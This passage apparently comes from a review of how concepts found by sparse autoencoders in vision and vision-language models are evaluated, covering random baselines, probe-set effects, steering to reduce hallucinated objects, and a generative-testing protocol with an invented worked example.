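The vectors kept near random directions had to maintain a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 such vectors have practically no chance of reaching any particular meaningful direction. To test interpretability, a language model described each latent and then predicted which texts activate it. The constrained vectors' latents still scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained version. Half of the texts in the test activated the latent, so broad descriptions may have scored too well.

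Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match trained autoencoders. Across all their comparisons, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 one-latent tests and 20 of 30 editing tests, and no single baseline comes closest on all three measures in the table. But the gaps are small enough that a good score alone is weak evidence of meaningful concepts. Their evidence on images is limited. They compared trained and random latents in CLIP by eye, and found some trained latents clearer at two layers and many ambiguous at two others.

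The study is compatible with the results of Klotz and colleagues, who used different scores and a baseline with no trained part, but it suggests a harder test of those results. MATCHScore and TAPAScore depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. An autoencoder with a trained encoder and random concept vectors might therefore do well on both, even though steering or ablating with those vectors would be meaningless.

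A latent may match the labels badly even if its concept vector is right, because the encoder computes the latent's strength inaccurately. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,072 known directions. A standard autoencoder recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98, but its latents' strengths had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Recomputing the strengths for each input by optimisation, with the directions fixed, raised the correlation to 0.98.

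Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, scored vision autoencoders without concept labels. They divided each image into 16 squares and had LLaVA describe each square. A language model read the descriptions and activations for five images that strongly activated a latent, and proposed a concept. It then predicted the latent's activation on every square of ten other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. They tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. Each average in the last column covers nine combinations.

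| Type of autoencoder | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

Good reconstruction therefore went along with low interpretability scores. The settings partly explain this, since a dictionary with a fifth or half of its latents active is hardly sparse. Most of the usual measures also correlated weakly with one another and with the new score, so whether a dictionary looks good can depend on which measure a researcher reports.

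All three evaluations undermine reconstruction as evidence of meaningful concepts. On artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found autoencoders that explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them frequent. In Klotz and colleagues' COCO results, reconstruction improved with size, but TAPAScore fell.

The studies differ on whether automatic descriptions can replace human judgement. Chiaburu and colleagues propose that they can, and in their user study the score had a correlation of 0.62 with people's results. However, that figure comes from only two latents and 14 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Shuffling the descriptions lowered the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so their content matters. This doesn't show that the autoencoder's training matters, and in the language model a similar score was barely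 different for trained and partly random dictionaries. The method also samples five strong and five random images, much like the sampling that failed the test of Oikarinen and colleagues. Scores based on human labels are safer where labels exist.

### How the probe set changes the concepts

Even a sound score depends on the image collection. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same methods to explain the same scene classifier with two labelled collections, ADE20K and Pascal.

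| | ADE20K | Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Top concepts for "hockey arena" | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Name given to neuron 239 | pool table | horse |
| Share of images with a dog | 0.5% | 12.0% |

Of 123 neurons named with both collections, 60 got very different names. Concept activation vectors, which a user learns from example images, also differed between collections. For the 32 concepts common enough to learn from both, the average cosine between the two vectors was 0.078, which is almost perpendicular. Each vector still detected its concept well within its own collection. The vectors may differ because a classifier can use a concept's surroundings, such as the rooms in which chairs appear, and these vary between collections.

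Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing images similar to those the model was trained on. This is feasible for a scene classifier but hard for CLIP, because its training set is huge and varied. It is impossible for outsiders if a company keeps its training data secret. A practical substitute is to use several collections and trust the concepts that turn up in more than one.

They also found that many labelled concepts are harder to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a scale where higher means easier to learn, "bathroom" scored 43.3. "Toilet" (39.9), "shower" (18.8) and "bathtub" (11.1) scored lower, though all three were among the top concepts in an explanation of "bathroom". If the model can barely detect a bathtub, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by their bathtubs.

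*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring part of this uncertainty by drawing many new probe sets from the original one, with replacement, naming the neuron on each and recording how often each name is chosen. If "horse" is chosen 55% of the time and "dog" 40%, neither name is reliable. But Pascal has no pool tables and resampling it can't add any, so a name can be stable under resampling and still change with another collection.

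### A short protocol

1. Include random baselines. Score an untrained autoencoder of the same size and at least one with random concept vectors and a trained encoder. Train each version several times, and report the difference from the baseline beside the raw score.

2. Keep some images aside. Use one set to choose and name latents and another to score them, since the best of thousands of latents will fit its own selection images partly by chance. Keep concepts as rare in the scoring set as they are in the collection, and use F1 or correlation, not accuracy.

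3. Change one attribute at a time. Check the edited images by hand, and count responses from latents matched to attributes that should not have changed. Include pairs in which the editor redraws the picture without changing any labelled attribute, because a latent may respond to traces of editing.

4. Report each concept as well as the average. An average F1 of 0.5 may hide a "brown upperparts" that works and a "purple underparts" that doesn't. For each concept, give the number of labelled images, its F1, its response to the edits and whether it also turned up with a second collection.

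## Testing concepts on the text a model writes

Static scores measure how a latent responds to labelled images. Generative evaluation changes the latent and compares the model's new text with the old. It is slower and noisier, but it tests the output that users read.

### Why a good static score may not carry over

The prompt affects which concepts a model uses. A leash in an image hardly matters for "What animal is this?", but it helps answer "Could this dog run into the road?" A static evaluation usually runs each image with one fixed prompt or none, so it can't measure how the model's use of a concept changes with the question.

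Earlier words also influence later ones. If an answer begins "A woman is walking her dog on a", the next word will probably be "leash" even if the photo doesn't show one. Ablating the "leash" latent at that point might not change the next word, even though the same latent might have led the model to write "walking" earlier.

Answers are open-ended and vary between samples. Out of five answers to the same question, three might say "leash", one "lead" and one neither. A test therefore has to measure how often a concept is mentioned, and someone has to decide which words count as a mention. Users' photos also differ from benchmark images. They may be dark, blurred or badly framed, or show things that no benchmark labels.

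A yes/no test may underestimate how often a model invents objects in free text. In an experiment in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), LLaVA described images and then answered yes/no questions about the objects it had mentioned. In about 10% of cases, it denied that the object was there, and a separate estimate of whether the object was present usually matched the denial.

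### Selection rules that remove the errors

CoX-LMM analyses a photo only if the chosen word occurs in both the model's caption and a human reference caption. As an invented example, suppose a model writes "dog" for 1,000 photos, and the reference captions mention a dog for 850 of them. Of the other 150 photos, 50 show a dog that nobody mentioned and 100 show no dog. The rule excludes all 150, including the 100 errors. If a leash on a hook caused 60 of those errors, the analysis would miss their main cause.

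It is better to check the 150 photos by hand and keep three groups: those where the model correctly mentions a dog, those where it mentions one that isn't there, and those where it misses one. A concept that is strong when the model mentions a dog that isn't there and weak when it misses one is a good candidate for ablation.

*Dr. No* uses a similar filter to find latents linked to declining to answer. It keeps only the unanswerable questions that the model correctly rejected and the answerable ones that it got right. This ties the latents to what the model did, but it excludes cases where the model answered an unanswerable question, which is the failure the method is meant to fix. On one of the paper's test collections, the unmodified model rejected only 33% of unanswerable questions, so the filter would have discarded the other two-thirds.

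The choice of task can have the same effect. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies only invented objects in captions because these have the clearest correct labels. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves errors about attributes and relations unexamined.

### Before and after the model writes a word

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* follows concepts inside Qwen3-VL-8B with a refinement of the logit lens. It multiplies a middle-layer vector h by a matrix J before applying the unembedding matrix. J is an estimate, averaged over many examples, of how a small change at that layer affects the last layer:

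score of word w = u_w · norm(J h)

Here u_w is the row of the unembedding matrix for w, and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. A concept is more readable the higher its name ranks in the vocabulary.

To test the prompt's influence, the researchers took 100 COCO images and chose three visible objects in each. They wrote one question per object, identifying it by colour, position or surroundings without naming it. An image counted as a success at a layer if each question made the requested object more readable than the other two. A model that ignored the question would never succeed, because the same object would rank first every time. The success rate was close to zero in the early layers and rose sharply in later ones. It rose much less with a plain grey image, so most of the effect depended on the picture rather than on hints in the questions. Eight other models showed the same general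 pattern.

The timing evidence comes from single examples. In one example, the model described a kite, a cat and a suitcase in one sentence. The concept "suitcase" was already highly readable in the later-middle layers when the sentence had reached "green" and then "vintage". Once the model had written "suitcase", the concept also became readable in earlier layers, because the word was now part of the input. A concept found in early layers at that point may therefore come from the text rather than the picture.

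In another example, the model was asked to list 16 objects in order, with or without an instruction to skip some of them. The two answers were identical through the seventh object, "magnet", after which the ordinary list continued with "hammer" and the other with "camera". The readable concepts at that point differed, even though the picture and the text written so far were the same. In a third example, which used a picture of a cup and a book, the model answered "cup" both to a direct question and to an instruction to ignore the book and name the other object. "Book" was much less readable with the instruction, which shows that the same answer can follow from different internal states.

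Readable concepts don't necessarily affect the answer, so the researchers also edited them. They showed the model a national flag and replaced the part of the activation that represented the country with the corresponding part from a run on another flag. When the question asked for the country, this redirected nearly every answer, even when the edit used only the direction for the country's name. When the question asked for the capital, editing even the broadest set of directions for forms of the name redirected fewer than half of the answers, while editing five directions chosen to reconstruct the activation redirected nearly all of them. An edit can therefore seem ineffective simply because of the question asked or the directions chosen.

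The researchers also started from a grey image and restored the country information. With their largest set of directions, this recovered about 85% of the correct capitals, but the information was both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases. The model could usually find the capital in another way. These were short factual answers about flags, and the model may have even more ways to produce descriptions of everyday photos.

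In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the question to decide which concepts to strengthen. They grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder into 64 clusters and trained small networks to select clusters for each question. In LLaVA-1.6, accuracy rose by 12.1 percentage points on questions about spatial relations but fell by 8.3 points on counting. The result supports choosing concepts by question, but it doesn't show that the unmodified model selects them the same way.

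### Editing concepts to reduce invented objects

*A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes two standard tests for invented objects. POPE asks the model only for yes or no answers about whether an object is in a picture, while CHAIR examines the captions the model writes. CHAIR measures the share of captions with at least one invented object and the share of mentioned objects that are invented.

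Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 latents on the vision encoder of LLaVA 1.5. Ten latents were among the 20 strongest for every image and seemed to represent general textures or colours. The other ten varied with the image and matched things such as cats or grass.

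Setting these image-specific latents to zero lowered accuracy on POPE from 84.6% to 63.1%. Zeroing the ten constant latents or random latents changed it by at most 0.3 percentage points. The random latents are a weak control because many of them were probably already inactive. They came from outside the 20 strongest, and the autoencoder allows only about 20 to be active at once.

The drop seems to come mainly from the edited model missing real objects, although Lyu and colleagues interpret it as an increase in invented ones. POPE normally asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects. If it did so here, the reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that "yes" answers fell from 87% to 50% for objects in the picture and rose only from 18% to 24% for absent ones.

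Their correction method, Contrastive Neuron Steering, compares the latents for a picture with those for a noisy copy:

new strength = z + λ(z − z′)

Here z is the latent's strength on the clean picture and z′ is its strength on the noisy one. With λ = 1, which worked best, a latent that falls from 2.0 to 0.5 under noise is raised to 3.5. The method leaves the ten constant latents unchanged. It edits the picture's representation once, before the model starts writing.

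The table shows the effect on five models. The POPE column gives the gain in accuracy on questions about randomly chosen objects.

| Model | POPE gain, points | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 3.15 | 57.4% → 52.2% | 17.6% → 15.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.13 | 55.1% → 51.2% | 16.4% → 14.8% |
| Qwen-VL | 3.06 | 52.1% → 48.7% | 16.7% → 14.2% |
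| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3.01 | 50.4% → 47.6% | 14.7% → 13.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 2.95 | 30.2% → 29.2% | 10.9% → 9.6% |

The gains on POPE are almost identical, but the fall in captions with an invented object ranges from 1.0 to 5.2 percentage points. The models happen to rank in the same order on both measures, but a difference of 0.2 points on POPE does not suggest such different effects on captions. The yes/no test is also little guide to how many errors remain. After the edit, about half of the captions from four of the five models still contained an invented object.

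On AMBER, another captioning test, the share of LLaVA 1.5's answers containing hallucinations fell from 36.4% to 34.7%, while the share of the pictures' objects that the answers mentioned rose from 51.0% to 52.4%. These results are evidence against the possibility that the model scored better on CHAIR simply by mentioning fewer things.

These results show that editing visual latents can reduce errors in free text, but the method changes many latents at once, so the results don't show which concept caused which hallucination. Lyu and colleagues rely on selected cases to show that. In one, the model reported a dog in a picture of sheep, and suppressing a dog latent corrected the answer. The main experiments compare the method with other ways of reducing hallucinations, but not with an equally large change to random latents.

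### Editing concepts to make a model decline

*Dr. No* studies errors in which a model answers a question that can't be answered from the picture. The researchers used LLaVA 1.6 and an existing sparse autoencoder. They made questions unanswerable by, for example, pairing them with the wrong image, asking about an absent object or removing the correct option. Every question offered "Unanswerable" as a choice. They then looked for latents whose activity distinguished questions the model correctly rejected from those it correctly answered.

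The final version of the method strengthens three latents linked to declining to answer and weakens three linked to answering. It edits only the prompt's tokens, and edits them more strongly when the latents for declining are already active. The table shows the results on UNK-VQA, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. The harmonic mean is low if either of the other two figures is low.

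| Method | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, rejected | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Prompt encouraging refusal | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Best method based on the model's uncertainty | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Steering without an autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

With the refusal prompt, the model does very well on the unanswerable questions only because it rejects almost every question. Dr. No has the best balance, but it beats steering without an autoencoder by only 0.5 points. The autoencoder lets researchers inspect what the edit changes, but these figures give little evidence that it makes steering more effective.

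A second collection, MM-UPD, pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. When the question didn't fit the picture, Dr. No raised this score from 53.4% to 57.6%, ahead of the best uncertainty-based method at 54.9%. It also raised the score from 37.2% to 45.5% when the options didn't fit the question, and from 24.6% to 30.2% when the correct option was missing, but the best uncertainty-based methods scored higher in these cases, at 49.4% and 41.3%. The researchers conclude that different kinds of unanswerable question need different signals. Because the answers were multiple-choice, the results don't show whether the same latents would make a model express doubt in a longer description.

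### Finding concepts in a generator's own outputs

Wang and Gao (2025), in *Deciphering Personalization*, fine-tuned image generators toward known styles at known strengths, then tested whether their method, FineXL, could identify the changes from the pictures. Because they had made the changes themselves, they could check the explanations against known causes. They tested only image generators, but the design could also work for vision-language models that write text.

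FineXL gives the original and the fine-tuned generator the same prompts. It encodes the pictures with CLIP and averages the difference between the two generators' vectors to get a single vector, V. GPT-4o looks at pairs of pictures and suggests words for what changed, such as "vibrant" or "abstract". To turn a word c into a vector f(c), the method encodes each prompt with and without the word and averages the difference. It drops words whose vectors overlap too much with those already chosen and solves

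V ≈ Σ w_c f(c)

The weight w_c estimates how far the generator has moved toward concept c. In one test, the researchers gradually increased the strength of a moustache edit in portraits, and the weight for the moustache concept rose from 0.04 to 0.90.

The FineXL paper compares FineXL with five other methods that describe changes in words. The error is the average distance from the true level of a style. In the selection test, the generators differed in two styles, and the explanation had to identify the right one.

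| Images used for fine-tuning | Error, FineXL | Error, best other method | Right generator, FineXL | Right generator, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic styles | 0.7 | 1.6 | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| Style Transfer | 1.6 | 2.1 | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| WikiArt paintings | 1.4 | 2.2 | 88.8% | 83.3% |

The 56% reduction in error that Wang and Gao report applies only to the synthetic styles. On the other two collections, the reductions are 24% and 36%. The percentages in the selection test are consistent with 18 cases per collection. If there were 18, FineXL leads by three cases on the synthetic styles and by one on each of the others. The best earlier method matched FineXL when there were only three levels of a style to distinguish, so FineXL's main advantage is in measuring finer differences.

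FineXL describes how two generators' outputs differ, but it doesn't find the internal cause of any one picture. A researcher could use the design for a vision-language model by fine-tuning LLaVA to write "friendly" whenever a dog wears a red collar. An explanation method should then identify the collar as a reason for "friendly" in the fine-tuned model but not in the original.

### No direct comparison yet

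The best test of the mismatch would score the same concepts on labelled images and on the free text that a model writes about ordinary pictures. No study described here does this. Kulkarni and colleagues come closest with their test of one-word answers to a white image, in which a latent's interpretability was a poor predictor of its steerability. The relation was even weaker when they repeated the comparison on a version of LLaVA with a different vision encoder and language model, where 46% of the latents with high interpretability also had high steerability, compared with 42% of those with low interpretability. Unlike free text, however, a one-word answer to a blank picture has no earlier words and little room for alternatives.

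In *Dr. No*'s smaller comparison, the latents were worst at detecting questions with a missing option. But steering with them improved the paired score more for those questions (5.6 points) than for questions that didn't fit the picture (4.2 points), where they were among the best detectors. This proves little because there were so few categories and their starting scores were so different.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a language-model latent whose strongest examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At moderate steering strength, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At a higher strength, the disclaimer disappeared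 completely. A label based on examples can therefore give the wrong idea of what strengthening the latent will do.

There is good reason to worry about this mismatch in vision-language models, but nobody has measured it. Researchers could take a few hundred latents, compute a static score such as TAPAScore for each, ablate each one while the model answers open questions, and correlate the scores with the effects of ablation. A strong correlation across several prompts would show that the static score, which takes less compute, is usually enough.

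### A protocol with a worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a "leash" latent affects LLaVA's descriptions of dogs. The figures below are invented.

1. Choose the pairs. The researcher collects 100 image–question pairs that played no part in finding or naming the latent. Seventy images show a leash and 30 do not. The set includes photos that people took themselves and cases where the model makes mistakes.

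2. Decide what counts as a mention. "Lead" counts, but "no leash" does not. A person who doesn't know which edit produced an answer checks a sample of the decisions.

3. Choose where to edit. Ablating the latent only on image tokens tests the information from the picture. Ablating it on every token also affects what the model carries forward from its own words.

4. Generate the answers. The model writes five answers per pair without an edit, five with the "leash" latent ablated and five with a random latent ablated. The random latent is matched for activity and size of edit, and all three runs use the autoencoder in the same way.

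5. Compare the text. Each column of the table below covers 500 answers, and the net effect is the difference between the last two columns.

| | No edit | "Leash" ablated | Random latent ablated | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention a leash | 62% | 18% | 57% | 39 points |
| Images with a leash | 80% | 24% | 74% | 50 points |
| Images without a leash | 20% | 4% | 17% | 13 points |
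| Other visible objects named per answer | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 | |
| Variety of words, relative to no edit | 100% | 97% | 98% | |
| Broken answers | 0% | 1% | 1% | |

Ablating the "leash" latent lowers mentions by 44 points, but ablating the random latent also lowers them by 5, so the net effect is 57 − 18 = 39 points. The third row shows that the "leash" latent also contributes to invented leashes, which a selection rule based on reference captions would have hidden. The remaining 18% of mentions may come from other latents or from the wording of the questions.

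Five answers to the same pair are not independent. The 95% margin of error for the net effect would be about 5 points either way if they were, and about 12 points if all five always agreed, because there would then be only 100 independent results. The effect is clear in either case, but an effect of 8 points might not be. The researcher can estimate the margin by resampling whole pairs, keeping each pair's answers together, and could also use several random latents to measure how much the control varies.

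The lower rows check for lost content and damaged text. If the number of other objects fell from 4.1 to 1.5, the missing leashes could be part of a general loss of detail. Checking for repeated phrases and unusual length is not enough to test fluency. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which such checks reported no broken answers, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. Qin and colleagues' limit on abnormally long answers would miss this damage. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's language-model experiments, random directions of matching size also reduced the variety of words, by about a third, so the random control needs the same checks.

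A model's text may depend on a latent even if ablating that latent alone has no effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could suppress any one of three related latents without harming recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, the text stayed grammatical but lost its content. If ablating "leash" has no effect, the next step is to ablate it together with related latents, such as "collar" and "dog walking".

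The change in mentions also combines the latent's direct effect on the word "leash" with its indirect effect through earlier words. For example, without the latent, the model may write "sitting" instead of "walking" and never reach a place where "leash" would fit. To separate the two effects, the researcher can give the model its original answer up to the word before "leash", ablate the latent and record the change in the probability of "leash". If that probability barely changes, but the model mentions leashes much less often when it writes the whole answer itself, the latent acts mainly through earlier words.

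### The cost, and the case for static tests

Testing each concept requires 1,000 new answers, since the 500 unedited ones can be reused. Lyu and colleagues measured an average of 3.19 seconds per caption for a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA on one graphics processor. At that speed, one concept takes about 53 minutes and 1,000 concepts take about 37 days, not counting the time to judge the text. Processing answers in batches would reduce the time, but a static test can score all the latents after a single pass through the images.

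Defenders of static tests can also argue that much of what these tests leave out is noise, such as sampling, disputes over synonyms and the influence of earlier words. Editing one attribute of a picture, as TAPAScore does, isolates what a latent responds to better than counting words in long answers. A generative test can miss what a latent represents. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a latent in an image generator that seemed to represent diagonal composition. A picture optimised to activate it showed clear slanted strokes, but steering with the latent produced ordinary images with no consistent diagonals.

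This is a good argument for using static tests to find out what a latent detects, but an explanation of why a model wrote "leash" also has to account for the prompt, the earlier words and the variation between answers. A practical compromise is to use static tests to choose a few dozen latents and run the slower test on those. The shortlist should also include some latents with low static scores, to show how often the static test rejects a concept that matters.
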